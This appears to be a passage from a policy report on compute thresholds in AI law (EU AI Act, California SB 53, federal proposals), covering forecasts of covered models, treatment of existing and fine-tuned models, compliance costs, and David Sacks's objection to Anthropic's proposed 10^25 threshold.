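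The growth rate g combines three trends. Epoch AI estimates in a 2025 report that investment in the computing cluster for the largest run has been growing about threefold a year. Each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed as it did a year earlier, and the longest runs get about 13 percent longer each year. Multiplying these gives about 4.4, close to the historical rate of 4.6 used in the report. In a later summary, Epoch AI puts growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from four to six.

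The choice of growth rate within that interval hardly affects the result. At sixfold growth, a fivefold margin lasts 0.9 years instead of 1.2. An error in C matters more. If the largest run actually used three times the estimated compute, the crossing comes almost ten months sooner. A lasting slowdown would extend the margin. The 2025 report assumes that investment growth will fall to 20 percent a year after 2030. If the other two trends continued, g would be about 1.8 and the same margin would last nearly three years.

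At current growth rates, new models would soon exceed a higher threshold. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a threshold has to start 1,024 times (4^5) above the largest run to stay above every model for five years. For GPT-6 Astra, that would be almost 10^30 operations. The 10^27 threshold that Jason Matheny suggested in 2023 is now only about 6 percent above Astra's estimated compute.

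The compute used in the largest known training run has grown more slowly of late, however. The estimate for Astra is about twice that for Grok 3, which came out nineteen months earlier. Fourfold annual growth would have produced a run of about 4 x 10^27 operations by Astra's release. The public data don't show whether the largest runs really have grown more slowly or whether larger ones are among the models without a figure.

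### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

The most detailed forecast of how many models will exceed the legal thresholds is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025 by Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. When they wrote, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two with more than 10^26.

Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data on past models. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year to 2028. They then divided each year's total among models of different sizes, as developers had in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. Because the inputs are uncertain, the result is a range of possible counts.

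The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Even 45 would be more than ten times the number of models now known to have crossed 10^26, the American threshold.

Kumar and Manning also expect each year to bring more newly covered models than the one before, because a few models use nearly as much training compute as the largest run and many more use far less. When the largest run has only just reached a fixed threshold, hardly any other models are above it. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold is a tenth of its size after about twenty months and a hundredth after about forty. The threshold then covers the much larger group of models that use far less compute than the largest run.

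A relative threshold, defined as a fraction of the largest run to date, avoids this because it rises as the largest run grows. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little change over time.

On Epoch AI's estimates, this relative threshold would have been about 2 x 10^24 operations after GPT-4's release, 4.6 x 10^25 after Grok 3's, and 9.4 x 10^25 after GPT-6 Astra's. The last figure is just under the American threshold, so the two rules would cover nearly the same new models today. If compute grows fourfold a year for two more years, the relative threshold would reach 1.5 x 10^27, fifteen times the fixed one.

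A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady, but it always covers at least the largest existing model. Exempting today's leading systems would require a threshold that is a multiple of the largest run's compute, which would cover no models on the day it is set.

Epoch AI's 2025 report used a somewhat different method and projected higher counts for 10^26. It projected the compute of each year's largest run and the number of notable models developers would release. It then drew a size for each model at random from the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest run. In the median scenario, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. This forecast reaches 80 about a year before Kumar and Manning's median.

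The report also considered what would happen if progress disappointed investors or AI boomed. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, only about three models a year come close to the largest run, and 61 models exceed 10^26 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and 528 models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI considers the power and money this would take plausible but unlikely. In all three scenarios, a threshold that caught a single model in February 2025 catches dozens or hundreds within five years.

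### How the forecasts have fared

So far, the known counts are well below these forecasts. All three models on the May 2026 list had come out by July 2025, so the known total at the start of 2026 was three, compared with Epoch AI's median forecast of 10. As of early December 2026, at least four are known. The median forecast for the start of 2027 is 30, and even the conservative scenario gives about 10.

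Kumar and Manning's forecast has two more years to run, but releases would have to accelerate sharply to meet it. Developers released about four known models above 10^26 in the 22 months after Grok 3 appeared. Reaching 45, the bottom of the interval, by the end of 2028 would take about 41 more, or around 20 a year. The forecast for 10^25 looks easier to meet. Starting from the 33 models of mid-2025, reaching the low end of 103 would take 20 new models a year and reaching the median of 165 would take about 38, compared with 18 in 2024 and 11 in the first half of 2025.

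The counts are incomplete, so this comparison is not strong evidence against the forecasts. Many of the strongest models of 2026 have no compute figure, and some of them may well have passed 10^26. The forecasts could be roughly right even if no one outside the companies can confirm it.

Part of the gap may also come from how people count models. Epoch AI's forecast counts distinct large training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Companies now release new versions every few months, and several of these may share one original run. A law that treats each version as a separate model would therefore cover more models than the forecast suggests.

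The forecast also includes only notable models. This makes little difference for a threshold near the largest training runs, where almost every model is notable, but it matters more as the largest runs move further past the threshold. Epoch AI found that only 156 of the 324 models likely to be above 10^23 counted as notable. If 10^26 becomes an ordinary amount of compute by 2030, the number of models above it could be much higher than projected.

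### Models, releases and firms

These totals are cumulative, so they can only rise, and they still include GPT-4 and other models that developers have long since replaced. A regulator who reviews models when they come out cares more about the number of new ones each year. In its yearly survey of the field, Stanford University's AI institute reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea (Stanford HAI, 2026). Releases fell in every major region from the year before, but the cumulative number above 10^25 kept growing.

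The difference also affects the comparison between fixed and relative thresholds. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold catches 14 to 16 models a year, or about 60 over the four years from 2025 to 2028. In that time, the count for the fixed threshold of 10^26 rises from zero to a median of 81. The relative threshold therefore catches only about a quarter fewer models, because it starts below 10^26. Most of the reduction comes toward the end of the period and afterward. The reduction is much larger relative to the European threshold, whose count rises by more than 140 over the four years.

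By mid-2025, three companies had trained 19 of the 33 models above 10^25. OpenAI had trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Eight developers crossed the threshold for the first time in 2024, but only one more, the Chinese company Huawei, did so in the first half of 2025, even though 11 more models crossed it. The number of developers is the better measure of the burden when a duty applies once per company, such as publishing a safety plan, while the number of models matters more when every model must be tested before release.

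The number of models could keep rising even if no new firm enters, because the leading companies now own far more computing power than a single training run at either threshold requires. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. A company with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If it used all one million for a single run, at 40 percent of their rated speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about three days. Companies use much of this capacity to serve customers and test ideas, but an amount of compute that was once unprecedented for a training run is now routine for them.

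More firms may still train models above the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. New entrants are more likely at the European threshold than at the American one, because a training run of 10^25 operations costs about a tenth as much as one of 10^26.

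## Does the law reach a model that already exists?

A high threshold spares existing models, but it also exempts every later model trained with less compute. Lawmakers who only want to protect products already on the market can do so more directly by exempting models released before a certain date (grandfathering) or by giving the developers of those models longer to comply, and the threshold itself can then be low.

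The EU set its threshold low enough to cover the leading models of the day, then gave developers two extra years to bring models they had already released into compliance. California set a threshold ten times as high, but its law has no exemption for older models.

### The European grace period

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under Article 111, developers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The delay covers all of these duties, including the extra ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

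A major revision of the Act left that deadline unchanged. The revision, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. As of early December 2026, developers of older general-purpose models have about eight months left before their deadline.

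Newer models have no such delay. The European Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, but it gained that power on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It can now evaluate a model, order its recall and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The grace period applies to most of the models known to have crossed either threshold. Epoch AI's May 2026 list, as CSIS reports it, has three models above 10^26, all released by July 2025. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. If these models were on the EU market before the cutoff, their developers do not have to comply for them yet. Companies replace their models so quickly that few may still be on sale in August 2027, which would make the two-year delay close to an exemption.

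The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also ease compliance for older models. Developers do not have to retrain these models where that is impossible. If information about the training data is missing, or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they can disclose the gap and justify it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

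The Act is more lenient toward existing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, than toward existing general-purpose models. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on its type, is exempt until its design changes significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply regardless, by August 2030. European legislators could have exempted existing general-purpose models in a similar way, but chose only to give their providers more time to comply.

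### Which duties wait for a release in California

California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", which AGORA's copy of the law defines as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. Because this includes past training, a company that trained such a model in 2025 became a frontier developer when the law took effect on January 1, 2026, even if it never trains another.

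Only one of the main duties depends on a release. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report lists basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only in-house does not have to publish a report for it.

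The other duties apply regardless of the model's age. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework for their frontier models, follow it and review it every year. By default, they must send the state summaries every three months of any assessments of the risks from using these models internally.

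xAI's Grok 3, with an estimated 4.6 x 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025. xAI owes no transparency report under SB 53 for the version it released then. But if Grok 3 caused a critical safety incident today, xAI would have to report it, and if the company passes the revenue test, its safety framework must cover the model too.

Large developers have some control over when an old model needs a new report, because they decide what counts as a substantial modification. They could choose a lenient standard, but they must describe how they decide in their published framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow that framework.

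### What the executive order asked about

Executive Order 14110 was mainly forward-looking. It required companies to report ongoing or planned activities to train, develop or produce "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful general models that could threaten national security. A company that had finished its training runs and planned no others would have had little to report under that requirement.

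However, another clause of the order, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), covered the results of safety tests on "any developed dual-use foundation model". This clause would have applied to a finished model above the threshold. Existing models fell outside it because the threshold was 10^26, and at the end of 2024, three weeks before President Trump revoked the order, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that level.

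### When the developer keeps training

Developers often train a model further after releasing it, so a law also needs a rule for whether an update adds to the model's earlier compute total or creates a new model.

SB 53 adds the developer's later training to the compute used to train the original model. The law sets no minimum for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so small updates can eventually push an existing model past the threshold. If a developer started with 8 x 10^25 operations and added 10^24 every month, the model would become a frontier model with the twenty-first update.

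The European threshold is also cumulative, but the Commission defines a model more broadly. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the developer later does to that model. If a company fine-tunes three products from one base model, the EU therefore treats them as a single model. In California, each could count as a separate frontier model, with the base model's compute included in all three totals.

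This broad definition also affects the grace period. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which suggests that a model first released in early 2025 keeps its extra time even if the developer trains it further in 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis from before the duties applied, covers two simpler cases. The original and the modified version both get the extra time if they both came out before the cutoff, and neither does if they both came out afterward. On the Commission's reading, developers have some reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, though the advantage ends in August 2027.

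California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, it would have remained a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning would have counted only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could apparently have trained a model with 9 x 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 3 x 10^25 and stayed outside the law. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

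### When someone else changes the model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes make a significant difference. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 x 10^25 operations to train, so a third would be roughly 1.3 x 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 x 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

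The test is relative because passing the same data through a larger model takes more compute. A fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold today. Its *General FAQ* presents this as deliberate, so that most developers can adapt existing models freely.

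A company that passes the test must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for the American order. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whoever does it. They derived this from a published scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of -0.15. Random variation in that data is about 1 percent, so they took a 2 percent drop in loss as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. The compute needed for it is:

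(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer would need 14.4 percent more compute, rounded up to 15. By the same formula, the Commission's one-third threshold corresponds to a drop of about 4 percent, twice the smallest detectable change.

Both tests assume that a small amount of extra training cannot change a model much. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which extra training using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks. But they had a practical reason to ignore small changes. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far more than any regulator could track.

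The European test also leaves a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 x 10^24 operations to train. If that is right, another company could push the total past 10^25 by adding 4 x 10^23, but it would not become the provider until it had added more than 3.2 x 10^24. Between those two amounts, the modified model is above the threshold, but neither company automatically has the duties that go with it. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 x 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third test is only a guide and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

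### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 x 10^25 operations, and the model then receives another 3 x 10^25, or 37.5 percent of the original amount. The total is 1.1 x 10^26, just above the American threshold.

| Law | Before the extra training | After, if the original developer did it | After, if another company did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model | Probably no frontier developer, since neither company used more than 10^26 itself |
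| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Same model, same presumption | The other company becomes the provider of a new model, also presumed to pose systemic risk |

In California, the original developer becomes a frontier developer when it begins the extra training run, if it intends the total compute to exceed the threshold. This is because the definition covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the resulting model. If another company does the extra training, the outcome is less certain, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and here one company used 8 x 10^25 operations and the other 3 x 10^25. A court might still attribute the original run to the second company, because the law includes that run in the model's total.

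In the EU, the extra training changes little for the original developer, whose model was already eight times over the threshold. The developer must keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date. If it first released the model before August 2025, it probably keeps the 2027 deadline. A second company that released a new model today would have no grace period.

### What stays out of the count

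A developer can also stay below a threshold because the law leaves out some operations. The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly available. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches staff better methods. A developer's estimate may also be off by 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 9.5 x 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.2 x 10^25.

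The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite distilled models that match ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute, and suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold. The Commission's broad definition of a model may narrow this gap when the same company makes both models, because it treats later development from one pre-training run as part of a single model. SB 53 does not mention distillation. If a company trains a small model from scratch on a larger one's outputs, probably only the small model's own training would count.

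Pistillo and Villalobos describe two other ways to make a model more capable with less of the compute that thresholds count. A developer can enlarge a model it has already trained instead of starting again, which they estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The Commission's guidelines, published later, count the compute behind reused weights, but enlarging a model still saves compute. A developer can also let a model do far more computation each time it answers. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. In both the EU and California, the training total excludes the computation a model uses to answer its users.

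Pistillo and Villalobos call these techniques potential loopholes, but developers may also use them to save money. A capable model can therefore end up below a threshold even if its developer did not intend to evade the law.

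## Do the duties fall only on firms that can bear them?

Critics of a high threshold have an argument that does not depend on how dangerous existing models are. It concerns who would have to comply:

1. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations costs so much that only wealthy firms do it.
2. Wealthy firms can afford the duties that apply above that line.
3. A threshold of 10^25 therefore overburdens nobody.
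4. So governments have no need to set the threshold above every existing model.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports the first part of this reasoning. It lists as an advantage that compute thresholds let regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. But it notes that a lower threshold gives regulators more models to review, and taxpayers pay for that work. So "nobody" is too strong, even if every covered developer is rich.

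The last step has a bigger problem. Whether a duty amounts to overregulation depends on how its cost compares with the harm it prevents, and a firm's wealth doesn't change that comparison. Suppose a duty costs a developer K dollars a year and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would cause H dollars of damage, the duty is worth its cost when:

Δp x H > K

To justify its cost, a duty that costs $10 million must reduce the annual probability of a $1 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. The formula does not include the developer's revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year could easily afford the $10 million, but the money would still be wasted if its model could not contribute to any such disaster.

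The formula leaves out a side effect that depends on a developer's wealth. A fixed cost can drive a small developer out of the market or keep it from entering, which leaves customers with less choice. If only rich firms cross the threshold, this is much less of a concern, and a smaller safety benefit is enough to justify the duty. The duty must still have some benefit, which depends on how dangerous the models between the lower and higher thresholds are.

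### From filing a report to admitting an inspector

The duties attached to compute thresholds have grown heavier since 2023. Executive Order 14110 mainly required developers to give the government information they already had. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a detailed rule that would have required developers to report their training activities and plans, the results of red-teaming (tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave), and their measures to meet safety objectives. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

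The order also created work for firms that train no models. American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services were supposed to check who their customers were and report foreign customers who trained large models. The Bureau proposed that rule in January 2024, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a compute threshold might have determined its scope.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to test those models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attackers and report serious incidents. To do this, a company needs people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

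California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other leading developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. As a supporter, Anthropic had reason to describe the bill as light. If that description is accurate, the law adds little burden for these companies but also changes little of what they do today. Its main benefit is to prevent them from quietly dropping these practices. A newcomer without such practices would have to develop them from scratch.

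Two federal proposals from June 2026 would bring in outsiders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. *US Federal*, a law firm's briefing (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), describes two levels of duty in the draft. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to a federal AI center. Large frontier developers would also publish a safety framework and hire auditors licensed by the center. The auditors would examine them twice a year and whenever the center's director asked. They would have to judge whether the framework was adequate and refer any sign of imminent catastrophe to prosecutors.

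Even so, a developer could release a model after a bad audit, though it would face disclosure and penalties. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls the draft a "visibility" bill for this reason. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years.

Anthropic (2026) proposed the heavier set of duties in its Advanced AI Framework. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, dates the proposal to June 10, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A covered developer would have to:

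- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify its compliance every year;
- publish a report on its overall catastrophic risk at least every six months;
- publish test results, in what the industry calls a system card, for each markedly more capable model and for any release with markedly weaker safeguards;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- run a security program, and regularly hire people to try to break into its systems;
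- engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator would see the uncensored risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review of whether the developer's conclusions are sound. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, presents the regular risk reports and outside evaluation as going further than the laws of California and New York.

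| Measure | Who has duties | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 | Report training plans, test results and safety measures | Government receives the results |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 | Test models, reduce systemic risk, secure models, report incidents | European Commission can evaluate a model |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish model reports and report incidents; large developers also publish safety frameworks | No mandatory audit |
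| Draft Great American AI Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Much the same as California | Licensed auditors, twice a year |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10^25 that also pass a money test | The list above | Independent evaluator publishes a review |

The potentially most expensive measure is one Anthropic offers only as an option. A government agency could bar a developer that had broken certain rules from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem. If a company earns $500 million a year and expects a new model to bring in 30 percent of that, a one-month delay would cost it $12.5 million in sales. A company that passes its evaluations would mostly pay salaries and fees.

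### What compliance might cost

Anthropic's list doesn't include prices, but a hypothetical budget can show how much the size of the firm matters. Suppose a developer needs twenty specialists to test models, write reports and run the security program, at a full cost of $400,000 each per year. Adding $2 million for outside evaluators brings the total to $10 million a year.

If the duties cost $10 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of its sales on them, and one with $10 billion would spend a tenth of a percent. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it. If the true cost were three times as high, the $500 million company would pay 6 percent, which is unpleasant but bearable, and the start-up would owe more than its entire revenue. The argument's second premise, that wealthy firms can afford the duties, therefore seems to hold across a wide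 range of costs. The same duties would clearly be unaffordable for a small firm, so the argument depends on whether small firms ever cross the compute threshold.

Most of these costs are fixed, which favors large companies. A safety framework takes about as long to write for one model as for five. Anthropic's proposal would require risk reports twice a year however many models a company sells, and would not require a system card for minor new versions. A large developer can spread the $10 million over a family of products.

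Who pays the evaluators also affects whether the evaluations are worth the money. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested government funding or a common industry fund, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they assess. The draft bill that the company later showed to members of Congress allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That spares taxpayers the expense, but it gives evaluators who want another contract a reason to be lenient. Anthropic had warned of "evaluator shopping" in the June framework and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

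### The price of reaching each line

The cost of the final training run can be calculated from the number of chip-hours it takes:

cost = C / (s x 3,600) x p

Here C is the training compute, s is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and p is the price of renting it for an hour. An Nvidia H100 that sustains about 40 percent of its rated speed performs roughly 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that run costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million.

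Heim and Koessler's estimates from 2024, $7 million and $70 million, are half as large, mostly because they imply that each chip performs about 7 x 10^14 useful operations per second. Developers rarely use their chips so well. The rental price matters just as much:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 million | $69 million |
| $2 | $14 million | $139 million |
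| $3 | $21 million | $208 million |
| $4 | $28 million | $278 million |

A price of $2 was reasonable for 2024. If rents have since fallen in line with Epoch AI's estimate that computing speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold each year, the same amount of computation cost about $1.07 in December 2026. A run of 10^25 would then cost $7.4 million and one of 10^26 about $74 million. But when chips are scarce, owners can keep rents high even as the hardware improves. Ranges of $7 million to $14 million for the European threshold and $74 million to $139 million for the American one are therefore safer than single figures.

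At the lower threshold of 10^25 operations, the duties could also fall on start-ups. A start-up could reach that threshold by renting about 3,200 chips for three months, though it would also have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. If the final run accounts for a quarter of the total cost, the whole project costs roughly $30 million to $56 million. A start-up that has raised $100 million can pay that, although a university department can't.

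Few start-ups have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and several of the 12 developers known to have done so by mid-2025 were among the world's largest companies. But the first premise, that only wealthy firms cross the line, depends on chip prices. If the price trend continues, a final training run of 10^25 FLOP will cost between $2.6 million and $4.9 million by the end of 2030, which many ordinary start-ups could afford. The premise will hold for longer at 10^26 FLOP, because on the same trend that run will still cost $26 million to $49 million in 2030.

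The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption has no revenue test, so start-ups that exceed the threshold get no exemption for their size. A start-up with one $10 million training run would owe the same kinds of duties as Google. It could try to convince the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but gathering the evidence also costs money. On the invented budget above, a year of compliance would cost about as much as the training run.

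### Tests of revenue and spending

American legislators have protected small firms more directly, by testing their revenue. SB 53's $500 million threshold counts all revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. A start-up with revenue below the threshold has only the lighter duties, even if it uses investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations.

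The draft Great American AI Act also uses revenue to separate large frontier developers from the rest. According to Samp and colleagues, its sponsors borrowed heavily from the state laws and would apply the audits only to large developers. For three years, the draft would override state laws that regulate the development of AI models, probably including those of California, New York and Illinois. A developer now facing three similar laws would then have one set of federal duties.

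Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can pay for an audit, but it can miss companies whose money comes from other sources. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could easily hire twenty safety specialists, yet SB 53 would still treat it as small.

Anthropic's framework would close this gap with a second financial test. It would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Both amounts count only AI revenue and spending, so a supermarket chain with a small research team would not be covered. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation.

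The spending test is much harder to meet than the compute threshold. By the estimate above, a final run of 10^25 costs at most about $14 million, so a company could train seventy such models a year before spending $1 billion. Even a run of 10^26 would take no more than 14 percent of that budget. Any developer that meets the spending test can easily afford to cross either compute threshold. In Anthropic's proposal, the money tests therefore determine which firms have duties, and the compute threshold mostly determines which of their models the duties cover, so the scheme is close to a rule based on the developer alone.

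A sales threshold is also a more reliable way than a compute threshold to limit the duties to firms that can bear them. As chips become cheaper, more small firms will cross 10^25 FLOP, but cheaper chips alone will not bring them $500 million in sales.

The framework would need to specify how to measure AI revenue. Many products now contain some AI, and a company that sells advertising could argue for years about how much of its revenue comes from AI. The framework also has no rule on affiliates, so a company might assign its sales to one subsidiary and its research to another, although the spending test would still cover the research subsidiary if it were large enough.

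### Sacks's objection

In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using regulation against smaller rivals. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company turns regulation to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him as blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

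The dispute turned to the 10^25 line a year later. On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a confidential draft bill to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework. Sacks responded the next day in a post that opened with the question "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He allowed that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

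David Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases his argument that a cutoff of 10^25 operations, about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, could cover developers of less capable systems. In his view, smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than rich laboratories would, and the established companies would gain.

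Sacks is right about the size of the gap. The largest known estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is 94 times 10^25. He is also right that fixed costs burden small firms more, as the invented budget shows, and that a start-up can now afford to cross 10^25. His objection would be a good one against a law that used this threshold alone, and it applies fairly well to the European rule.

EconoTimes' account of the November remarks does not mention the money tests, however, and under Anthropic's June framework they change the result. Three imaginary companies show how:

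- A start-up earns $20 million a year and spends $60 million on research, including one training run above 10^25. It passes neither money test and has no duties.
- A start-up with no sales spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research in a year and trains a model with 3 x 10^25 operations. It has all the duties, and a compliance bill of $10 million would come to less than 1 percent of its research spending.
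- A software company earns $600 million from AI products. It builds them on a model that another company trained with 4 x 10^25 operations, and its own additional training is small. Its status is unclear.

The software company best supports Sacks's warning about Silicon Valley. The framework applies to firms that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations, but it doesn't specify whether a firm that modifies a model must count the compute used to train the original. If legislators counted it, successful firms that had never trained a large model themselves could fall under rules designed for OpenAI. They could probably pay, since $10 million is under 2 percent of $600 million, but the duties would make less sense for them. A clause that counts only the company's own training would remove the problem.

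The word "eventually" in his post is also partly justified. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue that doubles its sales every year passes $500 million in a little over three years. By then it is a large company, but many more firms could reach that size as the industry grows. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. If lawmakers let the agency change the criteria on its own, a start-up might reasonably worry that the agency could lower the financial thresholds.

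Sacks's October post was about the draft bill, so the strength of his objection depends on what the draft kept from the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" that left some things out. The money tests would spare small developers, so Sacks's complaint would be correct if the draft omitted them.

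The dispute over cost reflects a deeper disagreement about what the threshold is for. Sacks wants the rules to follow the leading companies, and a model trained with a hundredth of their compute is clearly not among the most advanced. Anthropic bases its scope on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. On that view, a model does not become safe because someone else has trained a bigger one. Neither view settles whether models just above 10^25 are dangerous.

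### Who would gain?

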